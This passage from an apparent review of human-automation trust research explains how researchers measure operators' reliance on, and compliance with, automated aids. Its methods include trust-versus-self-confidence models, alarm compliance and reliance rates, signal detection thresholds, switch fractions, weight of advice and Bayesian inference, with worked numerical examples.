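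How much trust changed also depended on what the participant had done. A wrong recommendation lowered trust more when the participant's final answer was also wrong. When a participant's first choice was right and the aid disagreed, trust fell more if they gave up their answer than if they kept it. Reliance therefore affected trust even though every participant saw every recommendation. A right recommendation raised trust more when the participant's first choice was wrong, which makes sense if people judge an aid by what it adds to their own ability.

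### Trust compared with self-confidence

*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports four pasteurisation experiments in which operators rated their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in controlling the plant by hand. Lee and Moray's (1994) main finding was that operators tended to use automatic control when their trust exceeded their self-confidence, and manual control when it did not.

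Operators usually ran the automation for all of a trial or none of it, so a small change in the difference between trust and self-confidence could switch them from one to the other. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, fitted an S-shaped curve to simulated operators who behaved this way. With trust and self-confidence each on a scale from about 0 to 1, the curve gives a 25 percent chance of automatic control when trust is 0.3 below self-confidence, 61 percent when they are equal, and 88 percent when trust is 0.3 above. The chance is over 50 percent when they are equal because the simulated operators had a bias towards automatic control.

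Lee's time-series model accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 percent of the variance in the use of the three automatic controllers (Lee and See report 60 to 86 percent). This is a strong result, and a further experiment with different faults supported the same model. However, the percentage reflects more than trust, because the model also included self-confidence and a separate bias for each operator, which corresponded to the operator's general attitude towards automation. According to Gao and Lee's account of the 1994 work, use also depended on previous use. Operators using automatic control tend to keep using it, so a model that includes their last choice will predict the next one fairly well even if trust adds little.

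### How nearly equal trust leads to opposite behaviour

Two operators who begin with almost the same trust can end up behaving in opposite ways. Suppose both have a self-confidence of 0.50, and their trust in a pump controller is 0.52 and 0.48. By Lee and Moray's rule, the first switches the controller on and the second runs the pump by hand. The controller works well, so the first operator's trust moves towards 0.9, again by a fifth of the gap on each trial, and reaches 0.86 after ten trials. The second operator hasn't seen the controller work, so if trust doesn't change without evidence, theirs is still 0.48. The difference in their trust has grown from 0.04 to 0.38.

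The second operator has also had ten trials of practice at manual control. If that practice raises their self-confidence, they will need to trust the controller even more before they try it. Lee and See suggest that this kind of loop may explain the large differences between individuals in studies of trust. A researcher who saw only the final trial might look for a major personality difference between two operators who had started out nearly alike.

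The loop can also lead people to rely on automation too much. Researchers use "complacency" for poor monitoring of automation that usually works, especially when the person has other tasks. In *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, Farrell and Lewandowsky (2000) built a network of simple units that learns by changing the connections between them. The model reproduced complacency, the effects of task complexity and changes in the automation's reliability on complacency, and the benefit of periodically returning control to the operator. In a flight simulation that Lee and See describe, monitoring the engines without automation for ten minutes made participants substantially better at detecting the automation's later failures.

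Gao and Lee criticise several models, including Farrell and Lewandowsky's, for concentrating on inputs and outputs and leaving out the process between them. Their own model predicts trust and self-confidence as well as behaviour.

### A model of when people switch

Gao and Lee extended decision field theory, in which a person's preference for one option over another builds up until it crosses a threshold and the person chooses. In their model, the operator forms beliefs about the automation's capability and about their own. Trust follows the belief about the automation with some inertia, and self-confidence follows the operator's belief about their own capability. The operator's preference for using the automation is trust minus self-confidence.

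The threshold, which Gao and Lee set at 0.27 in their main simulations, changes Lee and Moray's rule. An operator using automatic control switches to manual only when trust falls more than 0.27 below self-confidence, and switches back only when trust rises more than 0.27 above it. Between those points, the operator keeps using the current mode. For example, if trust is 0.6 and self-confidence is 0.5, the operator could be using either mode, depending on which they were using earlier.

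Gao and Lee compared the model with data from 24 people who had run a simulated orange-juice plant for 38 four-minute trials. Faults affected the automatic control on one day and the manual control on another, and grew larger over ten trials. Half the participants heard sounds that reflected the state of the plant, and the others heard unrelated noise. The model accounted for 74 to 79 percent of the variance in reliance in the four combinations of sound and fault order. Gao and Lee chose some of the model's settings to fit the same data, so these figures show that it can describe the behaviour but not that it can predict it.

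Changing one setting at a time was more informative. In the condition with the 79 percent fit, removing the threshold cut the fit to 6 percent, because the simulated operators kept switching back and forth within a trial and the real ones did not. Removing the inertia of trust, so that trust immediately matched current belief, cut the fit only to 77 percent, although beliefs still lagged behind events. In this model, operators stayed in one mode mainly because of the threshold, so persistent reliance does not necessarily mean that trust itself is slow to change.

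The model also reproduces the difference between the pump and the target-cueing aid. When Gao and Lee simulated automation that failed and then recovered, the simulated operators went back to using it sooner if they could observe it while controlling manually. Gao and Lee suggest this may explain why some experiments found lasting disuse after a fault and others found none.

In the model, when operators cannot observe the automation, their belief about it drifts slowly back to its starting level. Someone who began with a high opinion of the pump could thus regain some trust while it was switched off, which Lee and See's account makes unlikely. The juice-plant data could not show whether this happens, because every trial began in automatic mode and even operators who preferred manual control regularly saw what the automation was doing.

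### Recovery after a bad start

Lee and See report that low reliability at the start led to lower trust and reliance even after reliability had improved, and that trust held up better when automation started well and got worse. These effects of early experience would soon fade if trust were a first-order process that closed a fixed fraction of the gap on each trial. If that fraction were a fifth, only about 1 percent of the original gap would remain after 20 trials.

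Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, tested how trust changed over 300 trials as an automated aid became more or less reliable. Participants identified the dominant colour in a display, with a recommendation from the aid. For one group, the aid's reliability fell from 100 to 50 percent, and trust started high and declined, as we would expect. For another, reliability rose from 50 to 100 percent, but trust still declined. In a second experiment, reliability rose from 70 to 100 percent, and trust increased. Trust therefore grew as the aid improved only when its initial reliability was not too low.

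Participants received recommendations throughout, so a lack of exposure to the aid, as with a disused pump controller, cannot fully explain the result. They may have stopped paying attention to advice they had judged useless, or each new trial may have affected their trust less as experience accumulated. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues describe a model by Guo and Yang in which new trials have this diminishing effect. It treats trust as roughly the share of successes among all the outcomes a person has seen, with separate weights for successes and failures. With equal weights, trust is about 0.5 after 50 successes and 50 failures, and ten more successes raise it only to 0.55. In the first-order process with a fraction of one fifth, the same ten successes would raise it to 0.95.

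Jieun Lee's finding that trust recovered after a fault is compatible with either idea, if people are more forgiving of a machine that worked well at first. Rittenberg and colleagues recommend that people start using automation only once it is sufficiently reliable. If a company releases a poor screening aid and improves it month by month, screeners who used the first version may continue to ignore the aid even after it has improved.

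### Present trust and past experience in one score

A reliance score, such as the percentage of a shift that an operator spends on automatic control, therefore reflects both present trust and history. For example, suppose Gao and Lee's threshold of 0.27 applies to three operators whose self-confidence is 0.5. The first has a trust of 0.6 but has been on manual control since a fault last week, and so scores 0 percent. The second, with a trust of 0.3, and the third, with a trust of 0.9, have both been on automatic control throughout the shift and score 100 percent. The second operator scores the same as the third and far higher than the first, even though the first trusts the controller twice as much as the second does.

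Recording the order of events would help, because a change of mode gives more information about an operator's present trust than another hour in the same mode. A change shows that the operator's preference has just crossed a threshold, although the cause could be a change in self-confidence instead of trust. Researchers can also control the starting mode. If every trial begins on automatic control, operators with no strong preference will tend to stay there, and their scores will make them look trusting. Starting half of the trials on manual control would show how much of the score comes from the starting mode.

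## How reliance and compliance are measured

The operator of a pump controller can switch automatic control on and off, so a natural measure is the share of a shift spent using it. An alarm system usually stays on, so researchers look at what people do when it sounds and when it stays silent. If a system gives advice, researchers can also check whether people change their answers after seeing the advice.

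### Responses to alarms and to silence

The distinction between compliance and reliance in the narrow sense comes from Joachim Meyer. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), Meyer had students look for a visual signal with the help of a warning indicator. The students partly adjusted to how valid the warnings were, but kept responding to invalid ones throughout the experiment. The results suggested that trust in a warning system might have two dimensions, an idea Meyer developed in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004).

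The simplest measures of the two behaviours are rates:

compliance = alarms the person acted on ÷ all alarms

reliance = silent trials on which the person took no action ÷ all silent trials

Suppose our screening aid marks 80 of the 200 bags in a training session with a box, and the screener searches 60 of those 80. Compliance is 60 ÷ 80, or 0.75. The aid leaves the other 120 bags unmarked and the screener passes 114 of them, so reliance is 114 ÷ 120, or 0.95. Overall, the screener followed the aid on 174 of the 200 bags, or 87 percent, but that figure doesn't show that the screener overruled the aid on a quarter of the marked bags and only a twentieth of the unmarked ones.

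In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019) applied these formulas to certified screeners and students, half of whom worked with an aid. The aid never missed a gun or a knife, but it sometimes marked a harmless bag or the wrong object in a bag that contained a weapon. Certified screeners complied with 76 percent of its alarms and relied on 96 percent of its "no target" messages. The students' rates were 58 and 88 percent.

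Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest that the experts were better at estimating the aid's reliability, and so followed its correct recommendations more often. But experts who ignored the aid would also agree with it often, because both would usually be right. If an aid's alarms were right 75 percent of the time and it never missed a weapon, a screener who read every image perfectly and ignored the aid would score 0.75 for compliance and 1.00 for reliance. In the experiment, certified screeners with the aid were hardly any better at telling bags with weapons from harmless ones than those without it, which is what we would expect if they mostly judged the images themselves. Chavaillaz and colleagues also propose that the experts may have used the aid to confirm what they had already decided.

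Three of the 15 certified screeners who had the aid kept it switched off for the whole experiment. Because they received no alarms, they had no compliance rate, so the compliance averages leave out the people who rejected the aid most completely.

One way to correct for accidental agreement is to measure what people do without the aid. In our training session, the aid could run for a while with its boxes hidden. If the screener searches 48 of 80 bags that the aid would have boxed, and 60 of 80 similar bags when the boxes are visible, the boxes account for only 12 extra searches. Subtracting the baseline rate of 0.60 reduces measured compliance from 0.75 to 0.15.

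The reliance rate also doesn't show whether the screener passed those 114 unmarked bags without looking or studied each one for ten seconds and found nothing. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RelEYEance*, similarly criticize measures based only on a task's outcome, which can miss whether people checked what an AI system told them. They recorded where people looked during an AI-assisted monitoring task and built a measure of reliance from the gaze data.

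### How far an aid moves the decision threshold

Researchers can use signal detection theory to separate the influence of an aid from a person's own ability. Each X-ray image gives the screener an impression of how likely the bag is to contain a weapon. Bags with weapons tend to give a stronger impression than harmless ones, but some harmless bags give a stronger impression than some bags with weapons. The screener searches a bag when the impression is stronger than a threshold.

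The screener's sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average impression from a weapon and the average impression from a harmless bag. The threshold is how strong an impression must be before the screener searches the bag. Training might raise sensitivity, while a warning about a terrorist threat would probably just lower the threshold.

People who take account of an aid lower their threshold when it marks a bag and raise it when it doesn't. The distance between these two thresholds measures the aid's influence. Someone who ignores the aid has the same threshold in both cases and scores zero, however often they agree with it. If we also know the person's threshold without the aid, we can split the distance into compliance and reliance. For example, if a screener's threshold is normally 0, falls to −1.2 when the aid marks a bag and rises to 0.8 when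 it doesn't, then compliance is 1.2 and reliance is 0.8.

We can also calculate how far the thresholds ought to move. The best threshold depends on how common the signal is and on what each outcome is worth:

β = (chance of no signal ÷ chance of a signal) × (value of a correct "no" − value of a false alarm) ÷ (value of a correct "yes" − value of a miss)

Here β is how many times more likely the impression must be with a signal than without one before the person should say "yes". To calculate β after an alarm, we use the chance of a signal given an alarm, and after silence, the chance of a signal given silence. In the standard version of the theory, the best threshold is at ln(β)/d′, measured from the midpoint between the two averages.

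Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, compared people with this ideal. Sixty students played quality inspectors and judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective. Forty percent of items were defective, and these were longer on average. A small square turned red or green to show how an automatic classifier had judged the item. Students gained one point for each correct answer, lost one for rejecting a good item and two for accepting a defective one.

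Without the classifier, β is (0.6 ÷ 0.4) × (2 ÷ 3) = 1, so the best threshold is at the midpoint. With the more accurate of two classifiers, a red light raised the chance of a defect to 82 percent and a green light lowered it to 9 percent, so β is about 0.15 after red and about 7 after green. For a student with a sensitivity of 1, the best thresholds are about 1.95 on either side of the midpoint, or 3.9 apart. For a student with a sensitivity of 2.3, they are only 1.7 apart, because someone who sees the difference clearly needs the light less.

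| Student's sensitivity | Classifier's sensitivity | Best distance between thresholds | Average observed distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

Students fell furthest short of the ideal when the classifier was much better than they were. The classifier's light then moved their thresholds only about half as far as it should have. Their combined sensitivity with the classifier was 2.0, while the classifier's alone was 2.3, so they would have scored better by ignoring the rectangles and following the lights.

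A compliance rate would have made the same students look nearly ideal. If their thresholds were equally far from the midpoint, they would have rejected about 89 percent of the items marked red, compared with 98 percent for an ideal student. A student who ignored the light would still have rejected 62 percent of them.

The threshold measure needs more information than a rate does. Douer and Meyer could calculate the best thresholds because they chose the proportion of defects, the points and the overlap between the rectangles. At a real checkpoint, nobody knows exactly how many bags contain weapons, and it is hard to say how many minutes of delay are as bad as one missed knife. Screeners may also have a good reason to differ from the ideal if they have not yet seen enough of the aid to know how accurate it is. Douer and Meyer go beyond the measurement itself when they infer too little trust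 from a short distance between thresholds.

They also used a measure from information theory, the uncertainty that remains about a person's choice once we know what the aid displayed. Uncertainty about a yes-or-no choice is 1 bit when both answers are equally likely and 0 when we are sure of the answer. Our screener searched 66 of the 200 bags, so the uncertainty about each choice is 0.915 bits before we know the aid's output. Knowing whether the aid boxed the bag reduces the average uncertainty to 0.496 bits, or 54 percent of the original. Douer and Meyer call this percentage the person's responsibility for the choice.

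The ideal score with the accurate classifier was 12 percent, but the less sensitive students scored 46 percent, so this measure also indicates that they gave the classifier too little weight. But the measure has the same problem as the simple rates, because skilled people who ignore an accurate aid will still often agree with it. The aid's output will then help predict their choices, and their score will drop below 100 percent.

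### False alarms and misses

If people learn from false alarms to ignore alarms, and learn from misses not to assume that silence means there is no problem, then false alarms should lower compliance and misses should lower reliance. Dixon and Wickens tried to demonstrate this with two experiments, reported in *Automation reliability in unmanned aerial vehicle control* (2006), in which participants guided a simulated drone while searching for targets and monitoring its systems.

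Comparing two equally accurate aids shows why the difference matters. In a drill with 100 dangerous situations and 100 safe ones, each aid is right 160 times. The false-alarm-prone aid catches 95 of the dangers but also sounds an alarm in 35 safe situations. The miss-prone aid catches 65 dangers and sounds an alarm in 5 safe situations.

| | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an alarm is right | 95 of 130 (73%) | 65 of 70 (93%) |
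| Chance that silence is right | 65 of 70 (93%) | 95 of 130 (73%) |

A sensible operator would comply more with an aid that tends to miss events and rely more on one that tends to give false alarms, even if they thought both were equally good. Researchers call the chance that an alarm is right the positive predictive value, and the chance that silence is right the negative predictive value.

In *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, Chancey and Handley (2016) tested the claim with 88 participants, who flew a simulated aircraft and responded to a separate signalling system. Each participant used a version of the system that was 90 percent reliable and one that was 60 percent reliable. The errors were mostly false alarms for some participants and mostly misses for others. As predicted, false alarms affected compliance but not reliance, and misses affected reliance but not compliance.

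Participants rated their trust in the system's performance, process and purpose, the three bases of trust that Lee and See describe. Chancey's dissertation, *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (2016), which has the same design and number of participants, reports that false alarms affected both compliance and reliance through these ratings. The indirect effect on reliance came through ratings of process, and only among participants for whom the stakes were high. Misses did not affect reliance through any of the ratings.

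The finding that false alarms had no overall effect on reliance does not rule out an indirect effect, since an opposing effect could have cancelled it out. For example, false alarms might make people doubt how the system works, which lowers reliance, but also reassure them that it rarely stays silent when something is wrong, which raises it. But the evidence for the indirect effect is weaker than the evidence for the overall pattern. The experimenters controlled the errors but not the ratings, so something else may have influenced both the ratings and the behaviour. If the groups were equal in size, there were also only about 22 participants for each combination of stakes and type of error.

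False alarms are usually easier to notice than misses, so Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, made the two kinds of error equally noticeable. Their 68 participants monitored drones with a collision-avoidance aid. Compliance was higher with an aid prone to misses and reliance was higher with one prone to false alarms, although ratings of trust fell by similar amounts with both. The difference in behaviour therefore does not seem to depend on one kind of error being more noticeable.

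However, comparing two faulty aids cannot establish that compliance and reliance are independent. Suppose people comply with 95 percent of a near-perfect aid's alarms and rely on 95 percent of its silences. If the aid instead gives many false alarms, compliance falls to 60 percent and reliance to 85 percent. If it instead has many misses, compliance stays at 95 percent and reliance falls to 60 percent. These invented figures give the same ordering that Jackson and colleagues found, even though false alarms reduced both behaviours.

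Wiczorek and Meyer, in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications* (2016), cite three experiments in which false alarms lowered both compliance and reliance, while misses lowered only reliance. They consider two explanations for this asymmetry. False alarms may have a stronger effect on people's opinion of the whole system, perhaps because they are more noticeable. Or reliance may be more fragile than compliance, because missing a danger is usually worse than responding to a false alarm, so people with any doubts about an aid will stop relying on its silence first.

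Wiczorek and Meyer gave people a third option besides following or overruling the aid. Seventy-two students saw a blurry picture of nine digits for one second and had to decide whether it contained a 3. They gained or lost 10 points for each answer, and could give up 2 points to see the picture for another three seconds. The researchers described the task to half of the students as cancer screening with an alarm system, and to the other half as sorting two types of tissue with a "decision aid". The second description was meant to make mistakes seem less serious.

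When the aid was prone to false alarms, students in the cancer-screening group often paid to look again, whether or not it had indicated a target. Students in the tissue-sorting group looked again much less with the same aid. With an aid whose "target" and "no target" messages were equally likely to be right, students still checked "no target" messages more often, which supports the idea that people are especially afraid of missing a target.

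These results are suggestive at best. Risk and message type each had a statistically significant overall effect, but the analysis found no significant interaction between aid type and message type, which is where the asymmetry should have appeared. The two tasks differed in colours and labels as well as apparent risk. The evidence so far suggests that false alarms mainly affect compliance and misses mainly affect reliance, but false alarms sometimes reduce reliance too.

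Checking also makes simple compliance and reliance rates harder to interpret. If a screener opens a flagged bag only after a second look at the image, we could count the search as compliance with the aid or as the screener's own decision. Researchers who offer people a way to check need to report three rates for alarms (acting at once, checking, and ignoring the alarm) and three for silence.

### Agreement with advice and switching to it

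Many AI systems give a recommendation in every case, such as "approve this loan" or "reject it". One measure of reliance is the agreement fraction, which is how often people's final decisions match the recommendations. It also counts the many matching decisions that people would have made without the AI.

Researchers often measure reliance by asking people for a decision before showing them the advice, then letting them revise it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of how appropriately people rely on AI advice, 20 of which used this kind of sequence. Researchers can use it to calculate the switch fraction, which is how often people switch to the AI system's answer when their first answer was different.

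Suppose a loan officer decides 100 cases. The officer's first answer differs from the AI system's in 40 of them, and the officer switches to the system's answer in 22. If the officer never abandons an answer that the system shares, the agreement fraction is (60 + 22) ÷ 100, or 82 percent, and the switch fraction is 22 ÷ 40, or 55 percent. Another officer might initially disagree with the system in only 10 of 100 cases and never switch. That officer's agreement fraction would be 90 percent, even though the advice changed none of their decisions.

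It is important to check the denominator of a published switch fraction. Raees and Papangelis describe the fraction in their text as the percentage of decisions that people change, which would be 22 percent for the first officer, but their formula divides by the number of initial disagreements, which gives 55 percent. The formula is a better measure of how people respond to advice they disagree with, because it does not depend on how often they disagree.

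Asking people for an answer before showing them advice may affect how they use the advice. They may think harder about the case, or become reluctant to change their answer. Our baggage screener sees the image and the box at the same time, and might follow the aid more often than someone who had to decide before the box appeared. When people see the advice immediately, researchers can't observe whether each person changed their answer, but they can compare decisions with those of a similar group who received no advice.

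### Appropriate reliance

The switch fraction does not show whether the loan officer was right to switch. With two options, either the officer or the system must be right whenever they disagree. Suppose the system was right in 25 of the 40 disagreements and the officer was right in 15:

| | Switched to the system's answer | Kept own answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System was right | 18 | 7 | 25 |
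| System was wrong | 4 | 11 | 15 |

Raees and Papangelis describe two measures, proposed by Schemmer and colleagues in 2023, that we can calculate from this table. Relative AI reliance is the share of good advice that people accept after first disagreeing with it, here 18 ÷ 25, or 72 percent. Relative self-reliance is the share of bad advice that they reject when their own first answer was right, here 11 ÷ 15, or 73 percent. On this view, reliance is fully appropriate when both are 100 percent.

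We need both numbers because either is easy to maximise alone. An officer who always switched would score 100 percent on relative AI reliance and zero on relative self-reliance, and one who never switched would score the reverse. If our officer had switched in a random 55 percent of cases, the two scores would have been about 55 and 45 percent. The officer's actual scores of 72 and 73 percent therefore show some ability to tell good advice from bad. The officer was right in 29 of the 40 disagreements, compared with 25 for someone who always switched and 15 for someone who never did.

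Measuring both over-reliance and under-reliance is useful for evaluating changes to a system. Suppose a bank adds a message reminding officers that the AI system makes mistakes, and our officer then accepts 12 of the 25 good recommendations and only 1 of the 15 bad ones. The officer now follows bad advice much less often, but is right in only 12 + 14 = 26 of the disagreements, down from 29, because the message also made them more suspicious of good advice. If a study measured only how often officers followed bad advice, the message would look like a success. Thirteen of the 22 studies in the review measured over-reliance, but only eight measured under-reliance.

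Over-reliance also has no single agreed definition. Our officer switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 4 cases. The formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix divides this by all 40 disagreements, which gives 10 percent. Dividing by the 15 disagreements in which the system was wrong gives 27 percent. The traditional view, as Raees and Papangelis call it, also counts cases in which the person and the system made the same mistake from the start. If 10 of the 60 initial agreements were such cases, the officer ended up with the system's wrong answer in 14 of its 25 errors, or 56 percent.

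The highest of these figures is the hardest to justify as a measure of reliance, because the officer had made 10 of the 14 mistakes before seeing any advice. It may still be useful to a bank that wants to know how many of the system's errors its staff will miss.

Judging each decision by its outcome can give a low score to someone who follows the best available policy. Suppose the AI system is right in 90 percent of disagreements and the officer cannot tell which recommendations are wrong. The best policy is to switch every time, which gives the officer a relative self-reliance of zero. Raees and Papangelis argue that following an accurate system in every case is mere compliance, not appropriate reliance. But if people cannot tell good advice from bad, they cannot score well on both measures, and trying to do so would only make them less accurate. A low score may show that the interface gives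 people too little information to judge the advice, even though they may be using that information as well as anyone could.

The measures also require every case to have a known right answer. This is reasonable for a quiz or a simulated diagnosis, but less so when someone asks an AI system to draft a letter and keeps half of it. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have done little work on measures for generative AI, whose output people can accept in part.

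### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, people can move part of the way towards the advice. Researchers then use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a checkpoint manager expects a queue to take 40 minutes to clear. An AI system predicts 60 minutes, and the manager changes the estimate to 50. The weight of advice is (50 − 40) ÷ (60 − 40), or 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the manager ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that they adopted it completely. (The formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix has this fraction upside down, and would give 2.)

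The weight can fall outside this range. If the manager changed the estimate to 65 minutes, it would be 1.25, and if they moved away from the advice to 30 minutes, it would be −0.5. Some researchers use absolute values, but then a move to 30 minutes gets the same score as a move to 50. The measure is also unstable when the first estimate is close to the advice. If the system had predicted 41 minutes and the manager settled on 43, the weight would be 3, although the estimate had barely changed. If the first estimate and the advice are identical, the weight is undefined because its denominator is zero.

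People who use advice in different ways can have the same average weight. A manager who always moves halfway toward the prediction has an average of 0.5, and so does one who adopts every second prediction and ignores the rest. Researchers can tell them apart by looking at the weight for each prediction, which would always be 0.5 for the first manager and either 0 or 1 for the second.

Giving the system's estimate too much weight can make the manager's final estimate less accurate. If the manager's errors and the system's errors are independent and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the best weight for the system's estimate is the variance of the manager's errors divided by the sum of both variances. When the two are equally accurate, the manager should move halfway to the system's estimate. If the manager's errors have a standard deviation of 10 minutes and the system's have one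 of 5, the best weight is 100 ÷ (100 + 25), or 0.8. The manager's own estimate should still get the remaining 0.2, because it contains information that the system lacks.

### The same words for different behaviours

Authors do not always use "compliance" and "reliance" as Meyer does. In *Quantifying Compliance and Reliance Trust Behaviors to Influence Trust in Human-Automation Teams*, Boubin and Rusnock (2017) extended the terms beyond alarms. They defined compliance as accepting what automation does and reliance as accepting what it does not do. They measured both in a computer game in which 36 participants guided spaceships to planets by drawing routes. If a player did not draw a route for a ship within two seconds, the software drew one, which the player could replace.

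Boubin and Rusnock measured compliance by how often players left the software's route unchanged, and reliance by how often they let the software draw the first route. When the software imitated the player's own style, compliance averaged 79 percent and reliance 70 percent. When it drew wavy routes that sometimes missed the destination planet, compliance averaged 64 percent and reliance 60 percent.

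Players were understandably less willing to accept bad routes, but the scores measure different behaviours from those in a study of alarms. Accepting a route means leaving it alone, whereas complying with an alarm usually means doing something. A player who lets the software draw first is handing over a task rather than inferring from silence that all is well. Players with many ships on the screen may also fail to reach one within two seconds, which would count as reliance even if they had meant to draw the route themselves.

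| Work | Compliance | Reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Chavaillaz and colleagues | Rejecting a bag after a "target" message | Clearing a bag after a "no target" message |
| Boubin and Rusnock | Keeping a route that the software drew | Letting the software draw the first route |
| Raees and Papangelis | Not measured separately | Adopting an AI system's advice |

The same decision can therefore have different names in different fields. If a radiologist orders a biopsy because an AI system recommends one, researchers who study AI advice would call the decision reliance, while those who study alarms would call it compliance. If the system reports that a scan is clear and the radiologist sends the patient home, both would call the decision reliance.

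## When behaviour is evidence of trust

Suppose a radiologist orders a biopsy that an AI system recommends. Whether we call this reliance or compliance, we need three premises to conclude that the radiologist trusts the system:

1. Trust makes people more likely to rely on a system.
2. The radiologist relied on the system.
3. Other causes of reliance were absent, or were the same for everyone we are comparing.

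The first premise comes from Lee and See's model and the second from the hospital's records. Together they don't prove trust, just as a wet street doesn't prove that it has rained if someone may have washed it. The argument therefore depends mostly on the third premise, which is the hardest to establish. The hospital may require a biopsy whenever the system recommends one. The radiologist may have spotted the lump before reading the recommendation, or may fear a lawsuit for ignoring it.

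If nothing except trust could have led to the biopsy, we can conclude that this radiologist trusted the system. If researchers only hold the other causes constant, they can compare groups but cannot say how much anyone trusts the system. Suppose they give a better version of the system to a random half of the hospital's radiologists, who then rely on it more than their colleagues rely on the old one. The first group probably trusts its version more, but both groups may still distrust the system to some degree. The better version may also be faster, which would reduce time pressure, so the researchers would not have held the other causes constant.

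### How much one act of reliance shows

Because the inference is uncertain, we can work it out with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Imagine 200 baggage screeners, of whom 100 trust the screening aid and 100 do not. Suppose that 90 percent of those who trust it pass an unboxed bag without studying the image, and that 30 percent of the others do the same. We then see 120 screeners rely on the aid, and 90 of them trust it:

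chance of trust after reliance = (0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

One act of reliance has raised the probability that a screener trusts the aid from 0.5 to 0.75. If the queue is so long that 85 percent of the distrustful screeners also pass the bag without looking, the probability rises only to 90 ÷ 175, or 0.51. The same act is then almost no evidence of trust.

The strength of the evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the rate of reliance among screeners who trust the aid divided by the rate among those who don't. It is 3 in ordinary conditions and 1.06 under time pressure. The conclusion also depends on how common trust is among the screeners. If only 20 of the 200 screeners trusted the aid, 18 of them and 54 of the others would rely on it in ordinary conditions, so a screener who relied on it would have only a 25 percent chance of trusting it.

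A decision not to rely on the aid is evidence too, and it can be stronger or weaker than reliance. In this table, half of the screeners trust the aid in every situation, and all the rates are invented:

| Situation | Reliance among those who trust | Reliance among those who don't | Chance of trust after reliance | Chance of trust after no reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conditions | 90% | 30% | 0.75 | 0.13 |
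| Time pressure | 90% | 85% | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| High self-confidence | 40% | 10% | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Nobody can refuse | 100% | 100% | 0.50 | (never happens) |

Under time pressure, stopping to study the image is stronger evidence about a screener's trust than not stopping, because few screeners do it. When very self-confident screeners rely on the aid, that is good evidence that they trust it. Their refusal to rely on it is weak evidence of distrust, because most of those who trust the aid still prefer their own judgement.

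Watching a screener for longer helps us measure their trust in the automation only if the other causes of reliance vary. If a screener passes a hundred bags quickly under the same quota, we still can't tell whether they trust the automation or are just trying to meet the quota.

### What a good behavioural test needs

In a good test of trust, people who trust a system behave differently from people who don't. If nobody can refuse, both groups rely on the system, so their reliance is not evidence of trust (the likelihood ratio is 1). Boos, Herzog and colleagues (2022), in *A Compliance–Reactance Framework for Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction*, therefore count an action as compliance only if the person could have refused. They also require that the person noticed the robot's cue and understood it.

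This second requirement can change the results of a field study considerably. Suppose a delivery robot asks 100 pedestrians to step aside and 60 do so. Interviews suggest that only 70 heard and understood the request, and 45 of those stepped aside. The other 15 people who moved were avoiding a puddle or looking at a shop window. The compliance rate is 45 out of 70, or 64 percent, and a quarter of the people who seemed to comply did not. Boos and colleagues argue that researchers have to interview people because they cannot reliably infer their reasons from observation alone.

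Behaviour is also evidence of trust only when people have a usable alternative and something to lose. Wagner's *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations* illustrates the role of risk with a trust fall. A person who leans back gets 12 points if their partner catches them and 0 if not, while a person who stays upright gets 6 points either way. A person trying to maximise their expected points will lean back if they think the chance of being caught is above 50 percent.

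Changing the points shows what happens when a test lacks one of these conditions. If staying upright were worth nothing, even someone who expected a 5 percent chance of a catch would lean back, because they would have no better option. If a fall also left people with 6 points, they would lose nothing by leaning back, so even the most distrustful participants might try it. If staying upright paid 11 points, only people who put the chance of a catch above 92 percent would lean back. Leaning back therefore shows at most that a person's confidence in their partner is above some threshold, which depends on the alternative.

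For behaviour to be evidence of trust, the outcome also has to be uncertain. A writer who distrusts a spelling checker will still accept its correction of an obvious mistake, because they can see that it is right. Finally, researchers need to check self-confidence and workload. They can ask people beforehand how well they expect to do without the system, and either keep the workload the same for everyone or vary it deliberately. Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024) write in *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* that a measure of reliance "may just measure reliance" without an analysis of the whole situation.

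Meeting all these conditions at once is hard. Raising the stakes gives people a reason not to rely on the automation, and in Chancey's experiment trust ratings linked false alarms to reliance only when the stakes were high. But a convincing emergency puts people under time pressure and may make them overlook alternatives.

### Reliance without trust

*Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (Benk, Kerstan and colleagues, 2023), a review of 1,156 articles, uses the phrase "reliance without trust" for relying on a system despite having little or no trust in it. The simplest case is a person with no alternative. A pharmacist whose only stock records are in an unreliable database will use it even if they distrust it.

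People may also do what a machine asks because they see it as having authority. *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* reports two experiments in which a coach asked participants to continue practising a task after they had indicated that they wanted to stop. Most participants continued when the coach was a robot, although fewer did so than with a human coach. This is compliance, but it is hard to see what it could reveal about trust. Participants could have continued simply because it was easier than refusing, without believing that the robot was competent or would help them achieve their goals.

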